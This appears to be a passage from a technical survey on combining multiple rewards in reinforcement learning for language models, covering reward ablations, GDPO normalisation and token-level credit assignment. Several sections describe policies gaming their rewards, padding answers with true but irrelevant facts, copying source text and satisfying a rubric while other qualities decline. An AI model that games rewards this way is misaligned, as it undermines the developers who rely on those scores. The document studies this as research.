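Lowering the relevance weight hardly changed the amount of relevant text or the amount of text rejected as not factual. It mostly added text that the relevance model rejected and the factual model accepted, which is how these models would treat background copied from the passages. The longest answers have the best factual score mainly because they contain more copied text alongside about the same number of doubtful statements. A developer who lowered the relevance weight to get fewer false statements would therefore gain very little.

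By this measure, the relevance weight is more selective than it appears from the scores. It controls the amount of background and has little effect on the amount of error. It still affects completeness, because the background includes some of the information that a complete answer needs.

### Training without one of the rewards

Wu and colleagues ran the removal experiment on the development questions. With all three rewards, the policy scored 0.516 for relevance, 0.825 for factual accuracy and 0.266 for completeness, and its answers averaged 102 tokens. The table shows how leaving out one reward changed these figures.

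| Reward left out | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Completeness | ROUGE | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | −0.267 | −0.054 | +0.476 | −5.77 | +78 |
| Factual error | +0.200 | −0.185 | −0.443 | −1.11 | −24 |
| Completeness | +0.049 | −0.026 | −0.143 | −0.68 | −8 |

Leaving out any one of the three rewards worsened results in the category it scores, so the policy learned from all three. But leaving out the factual reward lowered completeness three times as much as leaving out the completeness reward.

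Without the factual reward, the policy tended to ignore the passages and answer from its own parameters, which led to many made-up facts. Ignoring the passages also lowered the completeness score, which measures how much of the required passage content an answer covers. Without the completeness reward, the policy was still rewarded for staying close to the passages, because the factual reward model accepts copied text more readily than paraphrase. The copied text included much of the required information.

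The sizes of the rewards also show that the factual reward was the stronger incentive to include passage content, even though its purpose was to prevent errors. Raising the completeness score from 0.266 to 0.742, the highest average in this experiment, adds only 0.14 to the policy's reward because the completeness weight is 0.3. One extra sentence that the factual model accepts 95% of the time adds 0.45 in factual reward on average.

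For example, all four policies answered a question about the cost of raising the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that ran aground off Italy in 2012. The passages give only a total of about $2 billion for the whole disaster, including compensation, refloating, towing and scrapping.

- With all three rewards, the policy introduced the ship, described the accident and gave the total along with what it included.
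- Without the relevance reward, it recounted the salvage operation at length and gave the total twice.
- Without the factual reward, it wrote one sentence, which wrongly gave $2 billion as the cost of raising the ship.
- Without the completeness reward, it gave the total correctly but left out the accident. It also gave the ship the handover date of a sister ship, the *Costa Pacifica*.

The same token estimate as before shows that the loss of factual accuracy was real this time. When the researchers left out the factual reward, the text rejected as not factual rose from about 18 tokens per answer to 28, even though the answers became shorter.

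The fall in factual accuracy without the relevance reward is harder to explain, because lowering the relevance weight to 0.2 had raised the factual score. Removing the reward lowered the score by 0.054 and more than doubled the estimated amount of rejected text, to 41 tokens. One likely reason is that the remaining rewards didn't discourage doubtful sentences, so an extra sentence raised the total reward whenever the factual model was more likely than not to accept it. Answers averaged 179 tokens, so many must also have reached the 200-token limit, which could cut off the last sentence.

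The relevance reward also covers repetition and incoherence, so leaving it out removed the only direct penalty for garbled text. The *Costa Concordia* answer repeats the word "refloating" within a list. Alternatively, the factual model may have learned to treat irrelevance as a sign of falsehood, which its training data made possible. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the reward models scored these answers and no workers marked them.

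Leaving out a reward made the model score worse on the corresponding behaviour than it had before reinforcement learning, because the remaining rewards pushed the score down. The relevance score fell from 0.514 in the starting model to 0.249 without the relevance reward, and the factual score fell from 0.735 to 0.640 without the factual reward. A removal experiment therefore measures both the lost effect of one reward and the unopposed effect of the others.

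### How the rewards moved during training

Wu and colleagues also tracked the three scores during training with all the rewards in place. The factual score rose throughout. Relevance rose quickly for about 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell at first and then rose. All three levelled off later in training. The researchers interpret this as competition between relevance and completeness, which resemble precision and recall in a search engine. Returning more results makes it less likely that something is missing but lowers the share that is useful.

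The order of events fits the behaviour of the finished models. Relevance could improve first because a model can easily cut irrelevant text by stopping earlier. Copying more from the passages then raised the factual and completeness scores but lowered relevance. The finished policy scored 0.516 on relevance, against 0.514 for the starting model, so almost none of the early gain remained. Completeness had risen from 0.065 to 0.266.

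The curves don't show how much relevance the policy lost for each gain in completeness, because the researchers rescaled every curve to its own mean and spread. A small change in one score can look as large as a big change in another.

### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues at Meta ran a similar set of experiments on a newer model, with no passages to copy from. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write out its reasoning before answering questions that call for long factual answers. The reward for an answer y to a question x is

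R(x, y) = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · 1[y is better than the reference answer]

T is the number of checkable claims that VeriScore finds in the answer, and F is the number that web evidence supports. F / (T + 1) is close to precision, the share of claims that are correct. The added 1 prevents division by zero when an answer has no claims. The second term rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each additional fact worth less than the one before. The last term, which the researchers call the relevance term, is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the strength of the last two terms. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead of the sum.

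The researchers added the relevance term because of a problem in early experiments. When they asked one model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and instead gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well for precision and detail even though it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

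The table gives averages over six sets of test questions. Supported and unsupported claims are counted per answer. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred an answer to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
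| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Without the relevance term, the reward for detail led the policy to pad its answers with general statements. The answers contained about eight more supported claims and almost no more unsupported ones than with training on precision alone. Precision therefore rose, but the win rate fell. The same thing happened in the reweighting experiment, where copied background raised the factual share without reducing the errors.

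Chen and colleagues chose the combination of precision and relevance for their main model, with no explicit reward for detail. It still produced 23% more supported claims than the original model.

The reward has separate terms for different kinds of quality, but all three terms apply to the answer as a whole. The researchers trained with a version of GRPO, so every token in an answer, including the reasoning tokens, gets the same advantage. In the Wildes answer, the correct statement of his profession would get the same credit as each fact about immigration law.

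The relative size of the reward terms matters. Suppose an answer has 40 claims, 30 of them supported, and the judge prefers it to the reference. The policy could add 20 true but irrelevant facts, but it would risk losing that preference and the 0.1 it adds to the reward.

| Weight on detail, λ | Gain from 20 irrelevant facts | Net change if the judge's preference is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.088 | −0.012 |
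| 0.01 | +0.093 | −0.007 |
| 0.1 | +0.138 | +0.038 |

In this example, padding increases the total reward only at the highest weight on detail, the setting where the win rate fell below 50% despite the relevance term. The example also shows a weakness of yes-or-no judgments, since further padding brings no extra penalty once the answer has lost to the reference.

Amatya and colleagues trained the same kind of model with and without the relevance term and found no measurable benefit from it. On biography questions, precision was 36.0% without the term and 34.2% with it. After they filtered out irrelevant claims, the figures were 31.6% and 30.1%. But they could run only 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number, and the reward barely rose, so this is weak evidence about the term's effect over a full run. The experiment does show how small the term's contribution to the reward can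 be. The judge preferred the trained model's answers about a third of the time, which added 0.03 to an average reward of around 0.3.

Their run without the relevance term produced more answers like the one about Wildes. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China and earned 0.84 for precision. Asked about Alexandre Hohagen, it explained the origins of his first name and surname and earned 0.75. The original model already made some supported but irrelevant claims before this training. The relevance filter removed 1.4 of the 12.0 supported claims in its average biography.

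### Which trade-offs recur

The table shows how each measure changed in the two studies when the researchers left out a reward. The starting point for Chen and colleagues is the version with all three terms and a λ of 0.01. They never trained a model without the precision term.

| Reward left out | Study | Factual measure | Coverage measure | Relevance measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Wu and colleagues | −0.054 | +0.476 | −0.267 |
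| Relevance | Chen and colleagues | +7.4 points | +5.5 claims | −14.9 points |
| Coverage | Wu and colleagues | −0.026 | −0.143 | +0.049 |
| Coverage | Chen and colleagues | +1.0 points | −3.8 claims | +2.6 points |

Relevance and coverage conflict in both studies. Leaving out the relevance reward raised coverage, and leaving out the coverage reward raised relevance. Because the studies' models, tasks and training methods differ so much, the conflict probably comes from what the rewards measure. Neither study's coverage score penalizes irrelevant material.

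The link between relevance and factual accuracy is less stable. Removing the relevance reward raised the factual score for Chen and colleagues but lowered it for Wu and colleagues, probably because their policies add different things when free to digress. Chen and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model can add widely known facts, which web evidence usually supports. Wu and colleagues' T5-large copied from the passages until it began to repeat and garble them. When Wu and colleagues only lowered the relevance weight, the copying did not reach that extreme, and their factual score rose too.

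The effect of a factual reward on length can also reverse. Wu and colleagues found that leaving out the factual reward shortened the answers. Chen and colleagues got longer lists of correct facts by training on precision alone. Supervised training had first reduced supported claims to 17.5 per answer, and reinforcement learning then raised them to 30.0.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found the opposite on questions from ASQA, the source of QA-Feedback. They rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages supported. Copied text is the share of an answer's words that fall in long verbatim matches with the passages. Exact match measures how many of the expected short answers appear in the answer.

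| Reward | Supported sentences (%) | Copied text (%) | Length in words | Refusals (%) | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Support only | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| Support, with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| Support, minus a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Training on support alone made the answers almost perfectly faithful to the passages but shortened them to about 14 words. The policy still copied from the passages, as T5-large had, but it copied very little text. The difference arose because Wu and colleagues summed the sentence scores, so each additional supported sentence raised the reward. When the reward is instead the share of sentences that are supported, an answer of one supported sentence already gets the maximum of 1.

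Chen and colleagues' formula is also a share, but it adds 1 to the denominator, which lowers the score noticeably when there are few claims. An answer with one claim, fully supported, earns only 0.5, while one with ten supported claims earns 0.91. The researchers added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but such a detail can affect whether a factual reward encourages long or short answers.

### How selective the control was

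Wu and colleagues left out each of three rewards in turn, and every time the change affected more than the category that reward was meant to affect. Leaving out the completeness reward had the most targeted effect. Completeness lost about 71% of its gain from reinforcement learning, factual accuracy lost about 29% of its gain, and relevance rose slightly. Leaving out either of the other rewards caused large changes in at least one category that the reward was not meant to affect.

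Chen and colleagues came closer to selective control when they added the relevance term to the precision term. The win rate rose by 10.9 points, while precision fell by 1.6 points and answers lost one supported claim on average. Raising the weight on detail, λ, from 0 to 0.1 was less selective. Supported claims increased from 29.0 to 44.2 and precision stayed within about a point, but the win rate fell by 8.7 points and unsupported claims rose from 10.8 to 17.0. The share of correct claims stayed nearly constant while the amount of error grew, which is the reverse of the reweighting experiment.

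A win rate measures general preference, so a rise may partly reflect clearer writing or some other quality. Chen and colleagues did no human evaluation because they considered it too expensive, at an estimated $4 per answer. Neither study shows how much the results vary between runs with the same settings, so small changes such as the 1.6-point loss of precision may be noise.

Neither study tried to hold the other categories steady by adjusting several weights together. Wu and colleagues changed only the relevance weight, and this affected other categories too. Raising the completeness weight at the same time might have preserved some of the lost information.

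### Ablations in captioning and research reports

Describing images raises the same problems, since a caption can be false, incomplete or padded. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images and text, on three rewards. Precision is the share of a caption's statements that are correct and refer to something a person could point to in the image. Recall is the share of a reference caption's details that the new caption covers. A language-quality reward covers clarity, fluency and coherence. The researchers weighted the rewards equally and left out one at a time. DCScore measures correctness and coverage, CaptionQA whether a caption helps to answer questions about the image, and CapArena preference over other models' captions.

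| Reward left out | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Precision | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| Recall | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
| Language quality | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
| Original model, before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |

Leaving out the recall reward barely changed the measure that includes coverage, just as leaving out the completeness reward only modestly affected completeness. Leaving out the language quality reward nearly doubled output length and improved two of the three measures, but preference fell sharply. Removing the relevance reward had similar effects.

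The captions grew longer here because leaving out the language-quality reward also removed a limit on length. Ye and colleagues gave that reward only to captions between half and twice the length of the reference. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the collapse came from worse writing and how much from longer captions.

The results also depended on how the training algorithm combined the rewards. Ye and colleagues normalised each reward separately among the captions for the same image, then added them up. When they added the raw rewards before normalising and kept everything else the same, DCScore fell to 38.0, below the original model's 43.3. Removing a reward therefore tests it under only one way of combining rewards, and the same reward might look useless or essential under another.

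*Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that precision and recall don't always conflict. It used the DREAM-1K benchmark to compare rewards for either quality alone with a reward for both.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 43.09 | 34.59 | 38.38 |
| Recall only | 36.35 | 39.93 | 38.06 |
| Both | 48.21 | 36.26 | 41.39 |

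Training on recall alone produced the highest recall and the lowest precision, as expected. But adding recall to the precision reward raised precision by five points and recall by nearly two. Policies trained on one quality had evidently not reached the best captions they could produce, so there was room to improve both. The form of the reward mattered here too, since a simpler combination of precision and recall scored about six points lower on precision than the full version.

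Removing a reward can also make little difference. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a model trained to write research reports, tested this with a reward for citations. The researchers continued training from step 650 to step 1300, both with and without that reward. The average score on four benchmarks was 60.6 with it and 61.2 without it.

Removing a reward late in training is a weaker test than training without it from the start, because the model may have learned to cite sources in the first 650 steps and continued to do so. Broad benchmarks may also miss a decline in citations. The same model's reward for correct formatting reached its maximum early in training. A reward that every answer earns in full can't favour one answer over another, so removing it late would change little even if it had been essential at first.

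Qualities with no reward can also decline. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after training, using strong language models as judges. The judges preferred the trained model when they applied the rubric from training, but preferred the earlier version when they assessed the answers without it. The trained model's answers met more of the rubric's criteria but were less factually precise, relevant and concise, qualities the rubric did not cover. More accurate judging against the rubric reduced the problem but did not remove it.

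### Requiring several qualities at once

All the systems so far that combine categories add up their rewards, so a policy can offset a fault in one category with a gain in another. Pham and colleagues tried a stricter rule, which multiplies the results of three tests to get each sentence's reward. The sentence must not be mostly copied, it must add information beyond the question, and the passages must support it. Failing any one test reduces the reward to zero.

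They compared this with a sentence reward in the style of Wu and colleagues, which checks only for support. The table gives averages over five question sets for Qwen3.5-9B. The error rate covers only sentences the model wrote itself and comes from a judge not used in training. Empty sentences are ones the checker accepts from the question alone.

| Reward | Error rate (%) | Copied text (%) | Empty sentences (%) | Refusals (%) | Length in words |
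|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.65 | 28.1 | 27.9 | 4.9 | 97 |
| Support for each sentence | 3.09 | 30.9 | 25.7 | 11.8 | 92 |
| All three tests | 2.87 | 22.2 | 13.3 | 0.2 | 109 |

The reward for support lowered the error rate but increased copying and refusals. Using all three tests reduced errors, copying, empty sentences and refusals, and made the answers slightly longer. In a blind comparison of 75 pairs of answers, people preferred the new model's answer 22 times and the original's 12 times, and had no preference in the rest.

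Leaving out one test at a time came closer to selective control than most of the removals in the other studies. Without the copying test, copied text rose from 22.2% to 33.3%, while empty sentences fell only from 13.3% to 11.2%. Without the test for empty sentences, those rose to 19.1% and copied text barely changed, at 21.3%. But leaving out the test for empty sentences also doubled the error rate on one set of expert-written questions, from 3.7% to 7.5%.

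The rule gives no credit for refusing to answer, so the trained model refused less often, even when the passages did not contain the answer. In those cases, the judge preferred the original model's refusal.

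## Giving each reward its own tokens

Multiplying the scores from several tests, as Pham and colleagues did, or adding them up produces a single number, so the update is the same whichever quality an answer lacked. Several methods from 2026 keep the rewards separate for longer. The simplest changes the order of two steps in GRPO. More ambitious methods apply each reward to the tokens responsible for it, which might let a developer change one category with less effect on the others.

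### Normalising each reward before adding

Suppose a policy writes four answers to the Mont Blanc question, and each gets 1 or 0 for relevance and 1 or 0 for accuracy. Ordinary GRPO adds the two rewards, subtracts the average total and divides by the standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reversed the order. Their method normalises each reward within the group of answers and then adds the results:

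A_k = (r_k − mean(r_k)) / std(r_k)

A = Σ_k w_k · A_k

Here r_k is the answer's score from reward k, and w_k is that reward's weight. A last step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch, so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger. The table leaves out that step and uses equal weights. Its standard deviations are calculated with a divisor of one less than the number of answers.

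| Answer | Relevance | Accuracy | Advantage, adding first | Relevance, normalised | Accuracy, normalised | Advantage, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.87 | −0.50 | +0.37 |
| B | 0 | 1 | +0.50 | −0.87 | +1.50 | +0.63 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −0.87 | −0.50 | −1.37 |
| D | 1 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.87 | −0.50 | +0.37 |

Adding the rewards before normalising gives A, B and D the same advantage. Normalising each reward first gives B a higher advantage than A or D, because only one of the four answers was accurate while two were relevant. In a large group where a share p of the answers pass a test, a pass normalises to √((1−p)/p) and a failure to −√(p/(1−p)). If one answer in ten passes, a pass becomes +3 and a failure −0.33. If nine in ten pass, a pass becomes +0.33 and a failure −3.

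This helps the policy learn a rare skill, but it also magnifies the judge's rare mistakes. If ten answers are equally relevant and the relevance model wrongly marks one as irrelevant, that answer gets a relevance advantage of about −3. The weights were equal, so B's extra credit also comes from the group's scores rather than the developer's priorities.

Liu and colleagues use the term "reward collapse" for the loss of information in ordinary GRPO. In their simplest case, a group has two answers, each scored on two pass-or-fail tests. If one answer fails both tests, the other gets an advantage of +0.71 whether it passes one or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between their scores. Under GDPO, passing both gives +1.41.

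In their next example, three answers each pass exactly one of two tests, so all the totals are 1 and GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. The researchers write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. That is true of each reward separately, but the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel when GDPO adds them with equal weights. Keeping the rewards separate would change the result here only if they went to different tokens.

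### Results with GDPO

In one test, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call external tools, running each method five times. The model received a reward of 0 or 1 for correct format and a reward from −3 to 3 for choosing the right tool and inputs.

| Training | Tool-call accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
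| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Dropping the division by the standard deviation would fix the two-answer example, because a gap of 2 would then count for more than a gap of 1. However, the policy trained without the division never learned the format.

In mathematics, the rewards were for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 1.5-billion-parameter model originally scored 29.8%, with 91.5% of its solutions too long. Training it with GRPO reduced that share to 10.8% but lowered its score to 23.1%. Training it with GDPO instead reduced the share to 6.5% with almost no loss of accuracy, for a score of 29.4%. The two methods were often within a point of each other on easier problems.

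The same experiments showed a weakness in using reward weights to steer a model. The length reward was far easier to satisfy than the correctness reward, and the policy learned to satisfy it within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. For a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of long solutions, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. One likely reason is that the length reward rarely differs within a group once nearly every solution meets the limit, and a smaller weight only delays that point.

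Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only to correct solutions. With GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of solutions over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the length weight now steadily increased the share of long solutions. The weight therefore affected the policy more predictably when the length reward depended on correctness than when the two rewards were separate.

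Other researchers have confirmed that the order of the two steps can matter a great deal. In Ye and colleagues' captioning experiments, adding the rewards first left the model worse than before training. *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) trained models on mathematics without using correct answers, with one reward for agreement among the policy's own answers and another for its confidence. Adding the rewards first let the confidence reward dominate the gradient by roughly a factor of ten, because its scores spanned a wider range. This is a simpler problem than reward collapse, and normalising each reward separately solves it too.

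### Sending a segment's reward only to that segment

GDPO still computes one advantage for the whole answer. Suppose answer A from the table, which was relevant but inaccurate, reads "Mont Blanc is about 4,800 metres high. Edward Whymper climbed it first." Every token gets an advantage of +0.37, so training makes the false name, Edward Whymper, more likely.

The problem grows with the number of rewards. If K rewards vary independently and equally, each contributes only 1/K of the variance in a token's total advantage. The other rewards contribute the rest, which is two-thirds with three rewards and nine-tenths with ten.

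Giving each reward its own tokens is easiest when an answer has separate parts with separate scores. In *SD-GRPO*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe three, five or seven pictures placed side by side. They compared each description's score with the scores for the same picture in the model's other answers, and applied the resulting advantage only to that description's tokens. In every setting, this worked better than a single advantage for the whole answer. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the gain in BERTScore, a measure of similarity to a human description, was 0.015 with three pictures and 0.028 with seven.

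Strict separation worked less well for scientific figures, whose captions refer to one another. It ignores how one part of an answer can affect the quality of another. Kim and colleagues got better results by averaging the segment's advantage with that of the whole answer. In GPT-4o's comparisons of captions from an 8-billion-parameter model, averaging beat strict separation by 17.5 percentage points.

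Assigning rewards to segments is harder for categories such as relevance and accuracy, because both apply to the same sentence. A method then has to find the tokens that matter for each reward.

### A discriminator that finds the relevant tokens

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) gives each reward its own tokens for prompts with several constraints, such as a required opening phrase or a forbidden word. A second model, the discriminator, reads the prompt, one constraint and the finished answer, then scores each token's relevance to that constraint between 0 and 1.

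To train the discriminator, the researchers collected answers that met a constraint and answers that broke it. To produce the second kind, they had a language model either rewrite a good answer to break the constraint with as few changes as possible, or write an answer without seeing the constraint. A strong language model then marked the stretches of text that were relevant to the constraint, and the discriminator learned to predict these marks.

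During policy training, a checker first decides whether the answer meets constraint k. The method then turns this verdict into a reward for every token t:

r_k,t = s_k · p_k,t

where s_k is +1 if the answer meets the constraint and −1 if it doesn't, and p_k,t is the token's relevance. Next, it normalises these rewards over the tokens of that one answer:

A_k,t = (r_k,t − mean_t(r_k)) / std_t(r_k)

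Finally, it averages A_k,t over the constraints and adds half of the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole answer:

A_t = A_answer + 0.5 · mean_k(A_k,t)

Suppose the only constraint is to avoid a certain word, and a ten-token answer contains it. The discriminator gives the forbidden word a relevance of 0.9 and each other token 0.1, so the token rewards are −0.9 and −0.1. After normalisation they become −3.0 for the word and +0.33 for each other token. If the whole answer's advantage is −0.5, the forbidden word ends up with −2.0 and every other token with about −0.33.

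The unrelated tokens got a small positive score from a broken constraint because normalising within an answer makes the scores average zero. The token-level part therefore only redistributes credit within the answer, while the whole-answer part determines whether the answer becomes more or less likely. A constraint that applies everywhere, such as writing in capital letters, makes every token equally relevant, so it adds nothing to the token-level part.

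The researchers also tried normalising over the tokens of all the answers to a prompt. This mostly gave worse results, which they attribute to long answers dominating the averages.

The table compares the method with GRPO on whole answers. In both, the whole-answer reward was 1 if the answer met every constraint and 0 otherwise. The figures are percentages on four instruction-following tests.

| Model | Method | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | AdvancedIF |
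|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Whole answers | 83.0 | 33.0 | 74.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | With token scores | 85.2 | 34.7 | 76.8 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Whole answers | 79.7 | 32.0 | 69.4 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With token scores | 82.3 | 32.3 | 71.8 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Whole answers | 76.2 | 24.2 | 66.8 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | With token scores | 79.5 | 26.2 | 68.6 | 38.0 |

The gains are modest but appear in all twelve comparisons. They depend on the discriminator identifying the relevant tokens. With random relevance scores, Qwen3-4B fell to 70.4% on IFEval and 61.8% on MulDimIF, well below ordinary GRPO. Running the discriminator added 8.5% to the computing time.

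### Replaying the answer without one checker's information

In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce MRTPO, which uses the policy itself, rather than a discriminator, to locate the tokens that matter for each reward. The method starts from GDPO's separately normalised advantages.

The method writes out the information each checker relies on as text. One experiment trained policies to turn questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. It used three separate rewards: for correct format, for a query that runs, and for a query that returns the right result. The corresponding texts were a statement of the required format, the database's error message, and a correct reference query.

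After the policy has written an answer, MRTPO feeds that answer back through the policy with all this information added to the prompt. It does so again for each reward, leaving out that reward's text. The policy writes nothing new. At each position in the answer, it simply produces its probabilities for the next token, and the method measures how much the missing text changed them:

q_k,t = √( JS(p_t with all the information, p_t without text k) / ln 2 )

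JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of two probability distributions is from their average. The score q is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they share no possible tokens.

These scores become weights that average 1 over the answer, and each reward's advantage A_k reaches token t multiplied by its weight:

w_k,t = (1 − β) + β · q_k,t / mean_t(q_k)

A_t = Σ_k A_k · w_k,t

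The setting β determines how much of the advantage follows the scores. Zhai and colleagues used 0.5, so half of each reward is still spread evenly over the answer. They also rescaled the result across the batch and limited how far the token advantages could differ from the even spread.

In one example, the policy's query reads from a table called "telefone", which doesn't exist. Leaving out the error message changes the predictions mostly at that word, so most of the penalty for the query's failure to run falls there.

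The effect on answer A about Mont Blanc could look like this. The accuracy checker's text says that Balmat and Paccard made the first ascent. With that text in the prompt, the policy would no longer expect "Edward" at the start of the second sentence. The word "Whymper" would change less, because it is the natural continuation once "Edward" is there. Suppose that "Edward" scores 0.6, "4,800" scores 0, and the average over the answer's 14 tokens is 0.05. The accuracy weights are then

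- 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.05 = 6.5 for "Edward"
- 0.5 for "4,800"

The accuracy advantage was −0.50 and the relevance advantage was +0.87. If the relevance advantage is still spread evenly across the tokens, "Edward" gets 0.87 − 3.25 = −2.38 and "4,800" gets 0.87 − 0.25 = +0.62. These figures leave out the rescaling and the limit. GDPO would have rewarded both tokens equally.

Concentrating the reward also makes the checker's mistakes more harmful. If the checker had the wrong names for the climbers, training would push the policy strongly away from a correct name. Spreading the reward evenly would have weakened that push, along with all the others.

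Leaving out one text at a time is also less reliable when two checkers use overlapping information. In QA-Feedback, the passages supported both the factual and the completeness rewards. Removing them from only one checker's text might barely change the predictions, even at a false name. Zhai and colleagues did not test rewards that overlap in this way.

*CoRT*, a related method, replays the answer only once more, without any of the criteria. It uses the change in each token's probability to reweight the combined advantage, so all the rewards share the same token weights. Its developers report an average gain of 4.4 percentage points over ordinary GRPO. When Zhai and colleagues tested it on instruction following, however, it averaged 60.8% against GRPO's 61.1% for one model and 56.4% against 56.5% for another, differences within the variation between training runs.

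### How much the separation adds

MRTPO and GDPO use the same advantages for each reward, so comparing them isolates the effect of which tokens receive credit. Zhai and colleagues trained on prompts with five to thirteen constraints, each with its own reward, and ran every method five times. The largest gains came on IFBench, whose constraints did not appear in training.

| Task | Model | Rewards | GDPO | MRTPO |
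|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFBench) | Qwen3-4B | 5–13 | 36.4% | 38.8% |
| Instruction following (IFBench) | Qwen2.5-7B | 5–13 | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Text-to-SQL, average of six tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 3 | 67.3% | 68.6% |
| Text-to-SQL, average of six tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 3 | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Tool calling, simpler test set | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 79.3% | 80.1% |
| Tool calling, simpler test set | Qwen2.5-3B | 2 | 82.4% | 82.6% |

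The gains of 2.4 and 3.2 points on IFBench are each a little more than twice their standard error. Across all the instruction-following tests, the gains averaged only 1.2 and 0.7 points, and Qwen2.5-7B did worse on MulDimIF. The result for the larger SQL model is the most reliable, because its scores varied by only about 0.2 or 0.3 points between runs.

The pattern fits the 1/K calculation, since an even spread dilutes each reward more when there are more rewards. But the tasks differ in many other ways. A cleaner test would vary the number of constraints within one task.

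With only two rewards, the main benefit was faster learning. After ten training steps on tool calling, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used the correct format in 97% of test cases with MRTPO, 2% with GDPO and 4% with GRPO. The format reward depends on a few tags, and spreading the credit evenly gives those tags only a small share of it. The lead was brief, though, as the training reward for format typically reached 0.8 at step 13 with MRTPO and at step 19 with GDPO.

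Two control experiments on the larger SQL model are more informative than these totals. In one, the researchers shuffled each reward's weights among the answer's tokens. In the other, they replayed the answer without any of the checkers' information and used the resulting single set of weights for all three rewards.

| Placement of credit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Even spread (GDPO) | 71.55% |
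| Shuffled weights | 71.03% |
| One set of weights for all rewards | 72.56% |
| Separate weights for each reward (MRTPO) | 73.15% |

The shuffled version kept the same weights but lost the whole gain, so the benefit depends on which tokens get the credit. Hu and colleagues found the same with a single reward. The shared set of weights kept about 60% of the gain, so most of the improvement came from finding the tokens that mattered to any of the checkers. Only about 0.6 points came from keeping the rewards on separate tokens. Only this last gain bears on whether categories can be separated, and it was measured on one model and one task.

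The separation is also far from complete. Zhai and colleagues measured where the scores fell for constraints whose checker reads a known part of the answer, such as a required closing phrase. For constraints that the answer met, that part made up about 10% of the tokens and received about 30% of the total score. Because half of the advantage is spread evenly across tokens, that part gets roughly 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20% of the credit, and the rest of the answer gets the other 80%.

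Some of that may be useful, because earlier tokens can prepare for the ones that the checker reads. In tool calling, the credit for a correct call fell mostly on the reasoning that led to it. Setting β higher didn't reliably help either. With one run per setting on the larger SQL model, accuracy was 73.6% at a β of 0.25, 73.4% at 0.5 and 72.8% at 0.75. Performance in *Rubrics to Tokens* declined when the token scores counted for more than half as much as the whole-answer advantage. These results, along with the mixture that worked best for scientific captions, suggest keeping part of each reward spread over the whole answer.

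### Missing information has no tokens of its own

Training can penalize the tokens of a false name, but an omission has no tokens to penalize. If answer A should also have given the year of the ascent, the mistake could be the full stop after "first", where the model could have written "in 1786"; the end marker; or any earlier choice that led the answer elsewhere.

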